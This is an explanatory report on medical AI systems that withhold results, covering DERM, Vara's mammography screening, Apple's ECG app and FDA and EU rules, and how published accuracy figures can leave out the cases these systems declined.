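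In May 2025, NICE recommended DERM for three years while the company collects more evidence. One condition works like a reject option chosen by people. A health professional must review the result for anyone with black or brown skin, because the studies included very few such patients. This applies even if the software's confidence is high. The limited data suggest that DERM missed no cancers in these patients, but NICE does not yet consider that enough. These patients are also more likely to have lesions on the palms and soles, which DERM cannot assess. The rule protects them from relying on an algorithm that has barely been tested on them, but they benefit less from faster results.

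Having someone check every discharge would remove much of the benefit. At two NHS trusts, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges that DERM proposed. An independent group working for NICE estimated that such checks could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. In the example above, that would mean finding one or two more cancers but sending perhaps 130 to 260 more people for further assessment. The lay members of NICE's committee preferred face-to-face assessment and worried that people discharged by software would not trust the result and would go back to their GP.

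DERM recognises only a few kinds of harmless lesion, so a patient discharged from the urgent pathway with a painful skin condition might still have to join the non-urgent queue to get a diagnosis. Clinical experts told NICE that this could simply move work from one queue to another.

### Mammograms: when a whole site goes back to radiologists

European breast screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram, although about 97% are normal. In September 2026 the German company Vara received CE certification for a system that can report a mammogram as normal without a radiologist. At least one radiologist must read any scan the system does not report as normal, according to MedTech Dive, which describes the certification as the first of its kind in Europe.

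Vara attributes the certification largely to monitoring. Its software tracks each screening site's equipment, cancer detection rate and recall rate, which is the share of women called back for more tests. If these move outside set limits, radiologists go back to reading every scan from that site, so the system in effect declines all of its cases, even those where the algorithm is confident. This protects patients if a new X-ray machine makes the algorithm less reliable, but the screening programme would need enough radiologists to take over. If it had cut staff because the AI was clearing half the scans, the remaining radiologists' workload would suddenly double.

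The monitoring is also slow to detect missed cancers, the most serious error, because only about 1 in 100 women screened has cancer. At a site that screens 1,000 women a month, missing a fifth of the cancers would mean two fewer diagnoses a month, and a drop that small in the cancer detection rate could easily be due to chance.

Vara's account of the certification gives no figures for how many scans the system will clear or how many cancers it will miss. The company's German study of more than 460,000 women found a higher cancer detection rate with AI. But the study tested AI as an aid to radiologists, so it is only indirect evidence for letting the system report alone. Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt autonomous reporting immediately.

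Some scans never reach such a system or are unsuitable for it. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a study in Aberdeen known as GEMINI, began with 17,153 women after leaving out those who had opted out or needed repeat images. A computer fault kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the AI, and its exclusion criteria ruled out another 1,260. The researchers evaluated it on 10,889 women, or 63% of the total. A comparison of detection rates confirmed that the computer fault was unrelated to cancer, and a hospital can fix such a fault. The exclusion criteria ruled out 10.4% of the scans that reached the AI, and a buyer can expect these exclusions to continue.

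### How well people handle the remaining cases

The error rate for the whole arrangement is

*S* × *E* + (1 − *S*) × *H*

where *S* is the share of cases the system settles, *E* is its error rate on those cases, and *H* is people's error rate on the rest. When *S* is small, *H* matters most. Suppose a system settles 85 of every 1,000 X-rays and makes 5 percentage points fewer errors on them than radiologists would. That prevents about 4 errors. If the radiologists' error rate on the other 915 rises by only half a percentage point, they make about 5 more, and patients are slightly worse off than before.

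Nash and colleagues see several reasons why *H* might rise. A list with fewer easy images is more tiring, and radiologists who rarely see a normal X-ray may become less confident about calling one normal. Trainees would also have fewer normal images to learn from. These concerns are plausible, but they report no measurements of them.

The size of the change differs greatly between uses. In the Danish study, abnormal images made up 72% of the original workload and would have made up 78% of what was left, a difference radiologists would hardly notice. In breast screening, about 10 women in 1,000 have cancer. If AI cleared 63% of the scans without missing any cancers, the rate would rise to about 27 in 1,000 among the remaining scans. Radiologists would still see mostly normal scans, but these would probably be harder to read because the AI would have removed the obvious ones.

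The best available evidence on people's performance comes from a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas, according to Contemporary OB/GYN (2026). The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds and which screening may have missed. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's test for showing that screening with AI was no worse. The AI's sorting evidently did not lead radiologists to miss more cancers overall. But at least one radiologist still read every scan, and the AI's marks may have made up for any harm from the sorting.

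A German study used stored mammograms to test a system closer to Vara's new one. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports that the AI alone found 84.6% of cancers in one comparison, while the average radiologist found about 87%. When the AI cleared 63% of scans as normal and helped radiologists with the rest, the combination did better than either alone. This is the strongest argument for letting a system answer only when it is sure, since an algorithm that is worse than a radiologist overall can still be better on the easy cases. But radiologists had read these mammograms as part of their ordinary work, so the study could not show whether they would read differently if the AI removed the easy scans.

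The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues is a reason to be cautious about that assumption, because clinicians missed more treatments when an AI withheld its prediction than when they worked unaided. Radiologists might similarly draw conclusions from the fact that the AI has not cleared a scan, though here they would probably become more suspicious and call back more healthy women.

Nash and colleagues suggest mixing a random selection of the images that AI has reported as normal into radiologists' lists. This would keep radiologists used to normal images and would also reveal the system's mistakes, which nobody would otherwise look for. The selection would have to be large if mistakes are rare. If 1 in 13 cleared images is abnormal, as in the Danish hospitals, radiologists would have to read about 40 of them to have a 95% chance of finding a mistake. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, they would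 have to read about 3,000.

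## What published performance figures leave out

To recalculate a system's accuracy with declined cases included, a reader needs to know how many cases it declined and how many of the people in those cases had the condition. Any study of such a system can produce these numbers, but they may be left out at several points before the results reach doctors, buyers or patients.

### How coverage disappears

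Suppose that 1,000 people with diabetes come to a clinic that is testing an invented eye-screening system.

| What happens | Coverage | Accuracy on answered cases |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has one attempt | 70% (700 of 1,000) | 93% (651 of 700) |
| Staff leave out 100 people with cloudy lenses, whose photographs all failed | 78% (700 of 900) | 93% (651 of 700) |
| Staff retake the other failed photographs | 94% (850 of 900) | 92% (782 of 850) |
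| The developer sees the results and raises the confidence threshold | 89% (800 of 900) | 95% (760 of 800) |
| The company advertises the system | Not stated | 95% |

The advertised 95% accuracy covers only the 800 people who got an answer. Of all 1,000 people who came, 76% got a correct answer. Some of the steps behind such figures are good practice. Retaking a photograph, for example, helps the patient, and it misleads readers only if the company does not report how many attempts people needed.

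The studies of Apple's ECG app show how difficult cases can be missing from the start. Apple recruited people who were either in atrial fibrillation or had a normal rhythm. In separate tests of version 2, Apple found that the app could not classify 20% of recordings with frequent extra beats from the heart's upper chambers, or 47% of those with a mixed rhythm. Few people with these rhythms took part in the main studies, so they hardly affect the published figures. Apple does not recommend the app for people who know they have another rhythm disorder, but someone who uses it because their heart is fluttering may not know whether they have one.

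The eye-screening system IDx-DR has a published coverage, or share of cases answered, of 96%, but its coverage was 63% before retries and eye drops. Apple used a stricter measure, counting only first recordings, but let participants practise beforehand.

Proven cases of a company choosing its threshold after seeing the results are hard to find, because companies usually don't disclose the settings they rejected. The Danish researchers who tested AI on "unremarkable" chest X-rays in 2024 compared three thresholds on the same images and published all three results. If a company made the same comparison and published only one result, readers could not tell that it had picked the most flattering one.

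A public protocol that fixes the threshold in advance would prevent this, but few devices have one. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised to a registered trial. They found these trials through links on FDA pages, so they may have missed some. A company can also agree a protocol privately with the FDA.

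A document may also report coverage in its body but omit it from its conclusion. Apple's 2020 paper on the ECG app gives the inconclusive rate from the first study and full tables for both studies. Its conclusion gives only a sensitivity above 98% and a specificity above 99%, without stating that both figures apply only to classifiable recordings.

### How Apple quotes the ECG app's accuracy

Apple used to give the inconclusive rate next to the app's accuracy but has often left it out since releasing version 2. In May 2019, Apple's web page for clinicians stated that 12.2% of recordings in the study were not classifiable. In a press release for the app's launch in Israel, Apple (2020) expressed the same result as the 87.8% of recordings that the app could classify. By March 2022, Apple had replaced the figures on the clinicians' page with those from the second study and no longer gave an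 inconclusive rate.

The instructions for users differ in the same way. Apple's *ECG App Instructions for Use* for version 1 include the 12.2% and the lower accuracy figures that count inconclusive recordings as errors, and warn that inconclusive results may be more common in everyday use. The *ECG app Instructions for Use* for version 2 omit all of this, although Apple revised both documents in July 2023.

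| Apple's material | Sensitivity and specificity | Inconclusive rate beside them |
|---|---|---|
| Apple page for clinicians, May 2019 | 98.3% and 99.6% | 12.2% |
| Apple press release, September 2020 | 98.3% and 99.6% | Given as 87.8% classifiable |
| Apple page for clinicians, March 2022 | 98.5% and 99.3% | None |
| Apple instructions, version 1, July 2023 | 98.3% and 99.6%, also 85.2% and 90.5% | 12.2% |
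| Apple instructions, version 2, July 2023 | 98.5% and 99.3% | None |
| Apple page for clinicians, Singapore, undated | 98.5% and 99.3% | None |
| Apple page for clinicians, UK, undated | 98.3% and 99.6% | None |

The change of study does not fully explain the omission, because the UK page quotes the first study but leaves out its 12.2% figure. Apple does not seem to have been hiding a worse result either. The tables in its 2020 paper show that version 2 declined 86 of the 1,060 recordings for which it produced a result, or 8.1%. This rate is lower than version 1's, even though the second study included recordings made after exercise.

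Apple's wording is accurate, since everything in the table limits the figures to "classifiable" recordings or results. But a doctor cannot tell from this wording whether the figures leave out one recording in a hundred or one in three. The 2022 page links to the 2020 paper, where a determined reader can work out the rate. For version 2, the paper also gives a sensitivity of 96.0% and a specificity of 97.1% with inconclusive results included, but these figures still leave out poor recordings.

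Both versions come under the same special controls, so the FDA's rules for this category evidently allow either kind of label.

### What surveys of FDA summaries found

For most AI devices, the main public account of the evidence is a summary on the FDA's website. Several research teams have counted what these summaries contain. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers 691 devices authorised up to July 2023. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covers 903 devices listed by August 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers only the 168 authorised in 2024. The four surveys below overlap, so their totals can't be added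 together.

| Survey | Devices | Reported sensitivity | Information on subgroups | Counted declined cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 24.0% | 8.7% gave results by subgroup | No |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 | 36.2% of the 505 with a clinical study | Of those 505, 28.7% gave data by sex and 23.2% by age | No |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168 | 32.1% | 15.5% gave participants' race or ethnicity | No |
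| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | Not counted | 9 of 34 registered trials reported a subgroup analysis | No |

Lin and colleagues also found that only 46.7% of summaries gave the sample size. *The illusion of safety*, a 2025 review of FDA documents, found that they often omitted details of the testing procedures and the people tested.

None of these surveys counted declined cases or failed analyses, and no other survey appears to have done so. There is therefore no known count of the AI devices on the US market that can decline a case, or of the device summaries that report how often this happens. The closest figures are for people excluded from trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues found that 42% of the registered trials of cardiovascular devices excluded pregnant women, for example, but these exclusions happen before the system receives a case.

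The low percentages look worse than they are, because the FDA's list includes products such as Siemens PET/CT scanners, for which diagnostic sensitivity may not be a relevant measure. The FDA may also have seen figures that the summaries omit. But if a summary gives neither the sensitivity nor the number of people tested, readers could not recalculate anything from a coverage figure alone.

Reporting can improve, as Lin and colleagues found results by subgroup for 2.5% of devices authorised before 2021 and 19.3% of later ones. The FDA's 2021 recommendations on transparency and bias may have contributed to the rise, but so could growing public concern about biased algorithms. The only comparable encouragement to report declined cases has come from the FDA's 2007 guidance and the STARD checklist.

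Public information is also incomplete outside the United States. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026) examined 20 products approved in Japan. None had published the race or nationality, sex and age of the people in its standalone performance study, and for 16 the only information was the number of cases. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) gave the public documents for 14 medical AI products between 6.4% and 60.9% of the possible points. The documents described what the output looks like for all 14 products, but gave the number of samples in each class for only 5. A buyer might therefore learn that "insufficient quality" is a possible result without being able to find out how common it is.

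### Who gets no answer

A system with 95% coverage may decline 5% of every group, or it may decline 2% of one group and 30% of another. The clearest evidence of uneven declining concerns illness. These figures come from the recordings in Apple's study of version 2:

| Rhythm on the hospital ECG | Recordings declined |
|---|---|
| Normal | 5% (24 of 463) |
| Atrial fibrillation | 7% (36 of 517) |
| Other, including heart rates outside the app's range | 32% (22 of 68) |

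Sensitivity and specificity exclude people in the last group, so the published figures would be the same if the app had declined all of them. The app labelled another 37 of the 68 recordings as atrial fibrillation, and the accuracy figures exclude those too.

Apple reports that unreadable recordings were more common when the signal was weak, particularly in people with a low body mass index, whose hearts may lie at an angle that produces a weaker signal at the wrist. Apple gives no rates for this group and does not break down declined recordings by age, sex or skin tone.

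The evidence on age and skin colour is suggestive but indirect. Older and Black patients made up a high share of those missing from IDx-DR's main results, though some patients were missing for reasons other than the system declining to give a result. Dexcom G7 glucose sensors failed more often in children and teenagers.

A device can be equally accurate across skin tones but produce readings less often for some of them, which a test of accuracy alone would miss. Apple tested its irregular rhythm notification, a separate feature that shines green light into the wrist to measure the pulse. Melanin absorbs this light, so darker skin can weaken the signal. Apple analysed 1.3 million readings from 1,124 people and found no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity between skin tones, though only about 5% of participants, or some 55 people, had the darkest of the six skin types on the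 standard scale. The watch also takes readings only when it can get an adequate signal, and Apple does not report whether this happened equally often for all skin tones. If the watch took half as many readings from people with dark skin, each reading could be just as accurate, but the watch could take longer to detect an irregular rhythm. Apple says it adjusts the light and the sensor to prevent this, which may well work.

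Outsiders usually cannot check such differences. Among the 691 summaries that Lin and colleagues examined, 49 gave results by sex, 37 by age, 17 by race or ethnicity and one by skin tone. Most studies are also too small to detect these differences reliably. Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300 people. If a system declined to answer for 10% of them, and 15% of participants belonged to a minority group, only four or five of the declined cases would come from that group at equal rates of declining. Even if the system declined that group's cases twice as often as others, the difference could easily be due to chance.

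### How declining can widen accuracy gaps

Letting a system decline its least confident cases can make it less fair even as its overall accuracy improves. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) calls this an "insidious failure mode", because the system seems to be working well unless someone checks each group separately.

A hypothetical system looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a drain, a tube that is easy to see on the image, and the system has learned to rely on the drain. Of 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung, 900 already have a drain and 100 do not.

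| Patients with a collapsed lung | Sensitivity with no declining | Declined | Sensitivity on answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 90% (810 of 900) | 180 | 97.5% (702 of 720) |
| Without a drain | 60% (60 of 100) | 40 | 53.3% (32 of 60) |
| All | 87% (870 of 1,000) | 220 | 94.1% (734 of 780) |

Overall sensitivity rises by 7 percentage points, but the gap between patients with and without a drain grows from 30 points to 44. The answers become less reliable for patients without a drain, whom doctors most need to find.

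This happens because the system's confidence relates differently to its accuracy in patients with and without a drain. When a patient has a drain, the system is usually right and confident, and its few mistakes tend to have low confidence, so declining removes them. When there is no drain, the system may find the collapse from a faint line at the edge of the lung, which gives it low confidence. If it misses the line, the absence of a drain leads it to report a normal lung with high confidence. For these patients, a confidence threshold removes many correct answers and keeps many of the mistakes.

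*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* uses margins to explain how declining cases can widen accuracy gaps between groups. A margin is positive when the system is right, negative when it is wrong, and further from zero the more confident the system is. The system declines the cases with margins near zero. Its accuracy on the remaining cases depends on how many have margins far above zero and how many have margins far below, which can differ between groups.

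The paper also found that declining can work well if the model is equally accurate for every group when it answers every case. A certifier could therefore ask a company to run its system with declining switched off and compare its accuracy across groups. This is possible whenever the software calculates an answer before deciding to withhold it, but not when a photograph is too poor for it to calculate anything.

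Even if a system were equally accurate across patient groups, it could still decline one group's cases more often. The system in the example declined to answer for 40% of patients without a drain and 20% of those with one. The paper covers only accuracy on answered cases and leaves the downsides of declining and the fairness of unequal coverage to later research.

### What regulators can do about incomplete figures

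The most direct remedy is a labelling rule. The FDA already requires the labels of integrated glucose monitors to describe how often gaps occur and how long they last, and it could require something similar in the special controls for other device categories. The disclosure can be short, since Apple's label for version 1 gives the inconclusive rate and both recalculated accuracy figures in two sentences.

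Regulators can also use laws against misleading claims. Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device is misbranded if its labelling is misleading, and regulators must consider what the labelling leaves out as well as what it claims. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising, including advertising for devices sold without a prescription. The EU's Medical Device Regulation bans labels and advertisements that mislead users about a device's performance.

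None of these laws mentions coverage, and regulators do not appear to have used them against a company for omitting it. They would have to show that the missing figure matters to users. That would be difficult to show against a company whose heart rhythm app declines 8% of recordings, if the company tells users that the accuracy figure applies to "classifiable" ones. The case would be much stronger against a company that advertised a sensitivity of 98% for an autism aid without mentioning that the aid gave no result for two-thirds of children.

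In 2024 the attorney general of Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' records, after investigating the very low error rates it advertised. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed that if it advertised such figures, it would explain what they meant and how it had calculated them. A similar condition for diagnostic systems would require companies to disclose when their figures left out cases the system had declined.

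Regulators could look for such omissions by comparing advertisements with official summaries. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) made this kind of comparison for 119 devices and found that 12.6% had marketing that did not match their clearance. The study looked for advertised AI features that the clearance did not cover, but did not check whether accuracy figures were complete. For Apple's ECG 2.0, a comparison would not have revealed the missing inconclusive rate, because the official summary omits it too.

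Public databases could fill that gap, but their coverage is incomplete. According to *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism*, EU law requires a public summary of safety and performance only for implants and for devices in Class III, the highest risk class. The skin cancer system DERM is in Class III, but the rule doesn't cover the chest X-ray system ChestLink, which is one class lower, although it reports some images without a radiologist. The EU database also records whether a device is software but not whether it uses AI, which makes a survey like those of FDA summaries much harder. In the United States, a public register of clinical trials can include results, but Abulibdeh and colleagues found them for only 12 of the 34 devices with registered trials.

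### The case for confidentiality

Manufacturers have some good reasons not to publish everything. Clinical studies can be expensive, and a competitor may use the published details to design a similar product and a study that product is likely to pass. Detailed results for difficult cases may also reveal how an algorithm works or which data a company used to develop it. US freedom of information law protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so the FDA removes them before publishing documents.

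In the summary of Apple's first ECG app, the FDA blacked out most of the numbers from the test on existing ECG databases, so nobody outside the FDA and Apple can tell how many of the "correct" negatives were really inconclusive results.

Two years later, Apple itself published how often version 2 failed to classify recordings with each of several rhythm disorders. Eyenuk published full tables for its eye-screening system EyeArt, including the eyes it could not grade. These disclosures suggest that companies can report declined cases without revealing anything vital, though they don't prove that the figures in Apple's earlier test were harmless to publish.

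The argument for secrecy is more convincing for thresholds, source code and training data than for counts of results. A reader can recalculate sensitivity and specificity under any of the usual methods with only the six counts in a 3-by-2 table, which has a row for "no result". The FDA could publish those counts and still keep the threshold confidential.

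## What current AI laws and standards say about declining

General AI rules could require every company to report declined cases, instead of leaving this to the special controls for each type of device. The FDA's draft guidance partly addresses such reporting, but neither it nor the EU's AI Act limits how many cases a system may decline.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Declined cases | Limit on how many |
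|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance on AI devices (2025) | Nonbinding draft | Companies should check the share that fail a quality check and calculate a worst case | None |
| FDA discussion paper on generative AI (2026) | Request for feedback | Refusing too often would count as a failure | None |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 | Law, but not yet applicable to medical devices | Not mentioned | None |
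| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Voluntary | Systems should fail safely at the limits of their knowledge | None |

A hypothetical example shows how much room this leaves. A system analyses recordings of heart sounds for signs of a diseased valve, and a company tests it on 1,000 patients.

| Result | Patients with the disease | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 95 | 25 |
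| Disease not detected | 5 | 475 |
| Declined: recording fails the quality check | 10 | 40 |
| Declined: confidence too low | 90 | 260 |
| Total | 200 | 800 |

The system declines to answer for 400 patients, so its coverage is 60%. Among the patients who get an answer, sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. If every declined case counts as an error, sensitivity falls to 47.5% and specificity to 59.4%.

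### The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) sets out what companies should submit when they apply to sell an AI device. The FDA still marks it as a draft and "Not for implementation". The agency once listed finalising it as a lower priority. Finalising it is now among the top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

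The most relevant advice, from the FDA, concerns software that checks input quality before the AI model analyses it. The FDA warns that the rejected cases "may actually be truly hard/difficult ones". Rejecting them would distort the accuracy figures and could leave too many patients without a result. In the FDA's example, two skin disease apps use the same diagnostic model, but app A seems more accurate than app B because it rejects more photographs, including good pictures of difficult cases.

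The FDA recommends that companies examine the rejected cases and check what share of all cases they make up. It also recommends recalculating the results for the worst case, in which every rejected case counts as an error. The makers of some eye-screening systems have already done this.

However, the advice appears under "pre-processing", the steps before the model makes its prediction. The company with the heart sound system could therefore apply it only to the 50 recordings that failed the quality check.

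| Declined cases counted as errors | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% (95 of 100) | 95% (475 of 500) |
| Only those that failed the quality check | 86.4% (95 of 110) | 88.0% (475 of 540) |
| All | 47.5% (95 of 200) | 59.4% (475 of 800) |

The second row leaves out the 350 patients whose recordings the model analysed before the software withheld the answer. The company could improve its worst-case figures by loosening the quality check so that the confidence threshold rejects the poor recordings instead.

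FDA reviewers would have other ways to notice the problem. The FDA asks companies to explain how they chose any thresholds and to account for everyone enrolled in the study. It also presents the draft's advice on testing as a supplement to its 2007 statistical guidance, which warns against discarding equivocal results. A reviewer with this information could probably work out that coverage was 60%, but the draft sets no minimum coverage.

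In its draft, the FDA discourages companies from choosing a threshold after seeing the test results. It advises them to fix the analysis plan in advance, keep the test data from the model's developers and avoid adjusting the model "opportunistically". But a company can follow all this advice and still choose a very strict threshold before the test begins.

The FDA's approach to margins of error only weakly deters companies from building systems that decline many cases. For the main results, the FDA generally expects companies to compare the worse end of the margin, rather than the estimate itself, with the performance goal. A system that declines many cases has a wider margin because it gives fewer answers to count. The lower end for the heart sound system's sensitivity is about 89%. If the company tested ten times as many patients and got the same proportions, the lower end would rise to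 about 93%, but coverage would still be 60%.

In the draft, the FDA also suggests assessing uncertainty by testing how much a device's output varies when someone repeats the measurement on the same patient. Such a study could show how often a patient gets an answer from one recording and none from the next. But the statistics the FDA recommends describe variation in the model's score, so they would not show this directly.

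### What users would learn from the label

The FDA lists measures that a label might include, such as sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and the counts of true and false results, but it does not list coverage. The label should also explain what each output means, give results for important groups of patients and describe "all known limitations". If missing inputs can prevent the device from giving an output, the label should explain how this affects performance.

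A label for the heart sound system could therefore give 95% sensitivity and specificity, with margins of error, and add that the system may not give a result for some patients. The company could argue that this describes the limitation. A reviewer could reply that users need to know it affects 40% of patients, and the words "all known limitations" would support that reply. The draft still leaves the outcome to negotiation between them.

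The draft's example of a public summary shows how easily declined cases can be overlooked. It describes imaginary software that checks ECGs for "Disease X" and reports disease, no disease, or an error if the ECG fails the quality checks. The first two results come with advice about further evaluation, but the error message contains only the reason for the failure.

The example study includes 25,000 patients, and the results table has only two rows:

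| Software's result | Patients with Disease X | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4,200 | 3,400 |
| Negative | 800 | 16,600 |
| Total | 5,000 | 20,000 |

All 25,000 patients have an answer, so either every ECG passed the quality checks or the imaginary company removed the ones that failed beforehand. The summary lists reasons for excluding patients, including pacemakers and ECGs of the wrong length, but not failed quality checks.

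This matters because the example passes its two goals by moderate margins. The lower end of the margin of error must be at least 75% for sensitivity and 50% for positive predictive value, and the results are 84% and 55%. Suppose the software had also rejected ECGs from other patients, and these patients made up 10% of each group. Under the FDA's worst-case method, the software would miss both goals, because sensitivity would fall to 75.6%, with a lower end just below 75%, and positive predictive value would fall to 43%.

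The example's explanation for ordinary readers has the same gap. It estimates that among 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have the disease, the software would find 168 cases and raise 136 false alarms. If 10% of patients in each group got an error message instead, the software would find about 151 cases and raise about 122 false alarms, and 100 patients would have no answer.

The FDA presents this summary as an example, and companies do not have to follow its format. But a company that copied it would publish no coverage figure, even if it had sent one to the FDA. Adding a third row for error messages would fix this without changing the rest of the draft.

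### Monitoring devices in use

Coverage is easy to monitor after a device goes on sale, because measuring it needs no reference standard. Suppose a hospital buys new electronic stethoscopes, and the heart sound system's coverage drops from 60% to 45% while its accuracy on answered cases stays at 95%. A monitoring plan that tracked only accuracy would miss the change, even though 150 more patients in every 1,000 would get no answer.

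In its 2025 draft, the FDA suggests that companies monitor for changes in patients, shifts in the input data and missing values. Any of these might cause a system to decline more often, but the FDA does not list the share of declined cases itself. The FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for devices on the 510(k) route unless the special controls for that type of device require one. For a new type of device on the De Novo route, the FDA may create a special control that requires a monitoring plan, which could include tracking the share of declined cases.

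In *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), the FDA later asked the public 15 questions about monitoring AI devices, on topics such as performance measures, data sources and what should trigger a closer investigation. None mentions declined cases or coverage. The FDA did express interest in ways of "detecting changes in input and output", and a rise in "no result" is a change in output. Comments closed in December 2025. The request was not guidance, so it created no duty to monitor anything.

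### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

In August, FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other new content. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect. Comments closed in October.

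Even so, the paper treats declining more directly than the draft guidance does. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, lists ten areas in which companies might test a device. Three of them bear on declined cases:

| Area | What would count against the device |
|---|---|
| Staying within its intended scope | Answering questions outside the scope, or refusing too many within it |
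| Judging its own uncertainty and deferring to clinicians | False confidence when the evidence is disputed or out of date |
| Recognising emergencies | Sending too few patients for urgent care, or too many |

Testing for both kinds of mistake would make it harder for a system to pass by refusing everything or answering everything. A device that sent every patient to the emergency department would also do badly, although in the studies of other systems a referral often counts as a safe way to decline.

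The paper does not appear to set a numerical limit on refusals. According to Innolitics, the FDA envisages companies setting their methods and pass marks before testing. If the heart sound system used generative AI, its maker might propose a pass mark that allowed it to decline 40% of suitable patients. The FDA could reject that proposal, but another company might propose a different limit for a similar device. Innolitics also thinks the FDA is considering shared tests, which would let reviewers compare refusals between products, much as NIST does with face recognition software.

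The paper's method of rating risk could leave out the harm of declining. It rates a device by how independently the device acts and by the consequences of relying on an incorrect output. A patient who gets no output isn't relying on an incorrect one, but could still be harmed by a delay. A device could therefore receive a low risk rating and lighter testing even if people badly need an answer from it.

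Some proposed studies would show how often a device declines in ordinary use. In a shadow deployment, the device processes real patients' data but doctors do not see its output, so researchers could count the declined cases without affecting anyone's care. This would also help with a problem described in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Hall Render. Many devices use a general-purpose model from another company, and that model may influence what the device declines to answer. If the other company updates its model, the share of cases the device answers could change even though the device maker has changed nothing. The FDA asked for views on how to handle such updates.

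### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classes most medical AI that needs a certificate from a notified body as high-risk. The high-risk requirements do not yet bind makers of medical devices. Under the original timetable they apply to these devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest.

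Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", and the instructions for use must state that level and the metrics used to measure it. The article does not specify whether accuracy includes declined cases. The maker of the heart sound system could state 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and explain that the figures apply only to patients who received a result.

Article 13 is a better basis for asking about coverage. It requires the instructions to describe the system's "capabilities and limitations of performance" and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect its accuracy. Giving no answer for 40% of patients is clearly a limitation of performance. A notified body could reasonably ask the company to state that figure, but the article does not mention a percentage, so another might accept a general warning.

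Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output and stop it safely. Declining could help a company meet this requirement, because doctors then decide the doubtful cases. But the article covers people's control over the system, not whether there are enough doctors to handle 400 of every 1,000 patients.

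The Act's introductory text also supports declining in some cases, suggesting that a system might safely interrupt its operation when something goes wrong or when conditions fall outside set boundaries. Like aviation rules, the text treats stopping as safer than continuing with a dangerous error, but it doesn't limit how often a system may stop, as aviation rules do.

More detailed requirements could come from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which have been writing standards to support the Act. The standards are voluntary, but regulators presume that a company following an officially listed standard meets the requirements that standard covers. A standard on accuracy could require companies to publish a row for declined cases, and the Act would not have to change. Delays in writing the standards were one reason the Commission proposed more time.

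### EU specifications for high-risk laboratory tests

Other EU rules can be much more specific than the AI Act about unclear results. Regulation 2022/1107 sets common specifications for some of the highest-risk laboratory tests, including those for HIV and hepatitis. It prescribes numbers of samples and minimum results, which the AI Act does not.

For tests that confirm an HIV infection, the specifications accept a positive or indeterminate result on a sample from an infected person, but not a negative one. This resembles counting declined cases as referrals. On its own, though, the criterion would also accept a test that was indeterminate for every infected person. The heart sound system declined 100 of its 200 patients with the disease. The criterion would accept all 100, and the system would fail only because it wrongly cleared 5 others.

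### The UK and voluntary standards

The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on rules for AI in health care. In October 2026, UK and US officials were still discussing how to regulate generative AI, according to *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The commission's work gives the UK a chance to require coverage figures before companies settle on their own ways of reporting them.

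In the United States, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework encourages organisations to build systems that can detect when they should not answer. Organisations that follow it document a system's "knowledge limits" and show that it can "fail safely" when it has to operate beyond them. The heart sound system could do well under this advice, because it withholds an answer when its confidence is low. The framework sets no maximum for how often a system may do this. NIST's face recognition tests do almost the opposite, counting a refusal as a miss even when the photograph was unusable.

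The international specification ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers how to measure the performance of AI classifiers, with measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. The results still depend on which cases a company includes. The heart sound system's accuracy is 95% for the 600 patients who got an answer, and 57% for all 1,000.

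## Language models that decline: scoring rules and first deployments

A language model writes free text, so evaluators must decide whether each reply is an answer before they can count how often the model declines. An eye-screening system with three possible outputs doesn't require this step, because "insufficient quality" is one of those outputs.

### Recognising a declined answer

Suppose a pharmacist asks a model whether a patient can take two drugs together. The right answer is no, because the combination can damage the kidneys.

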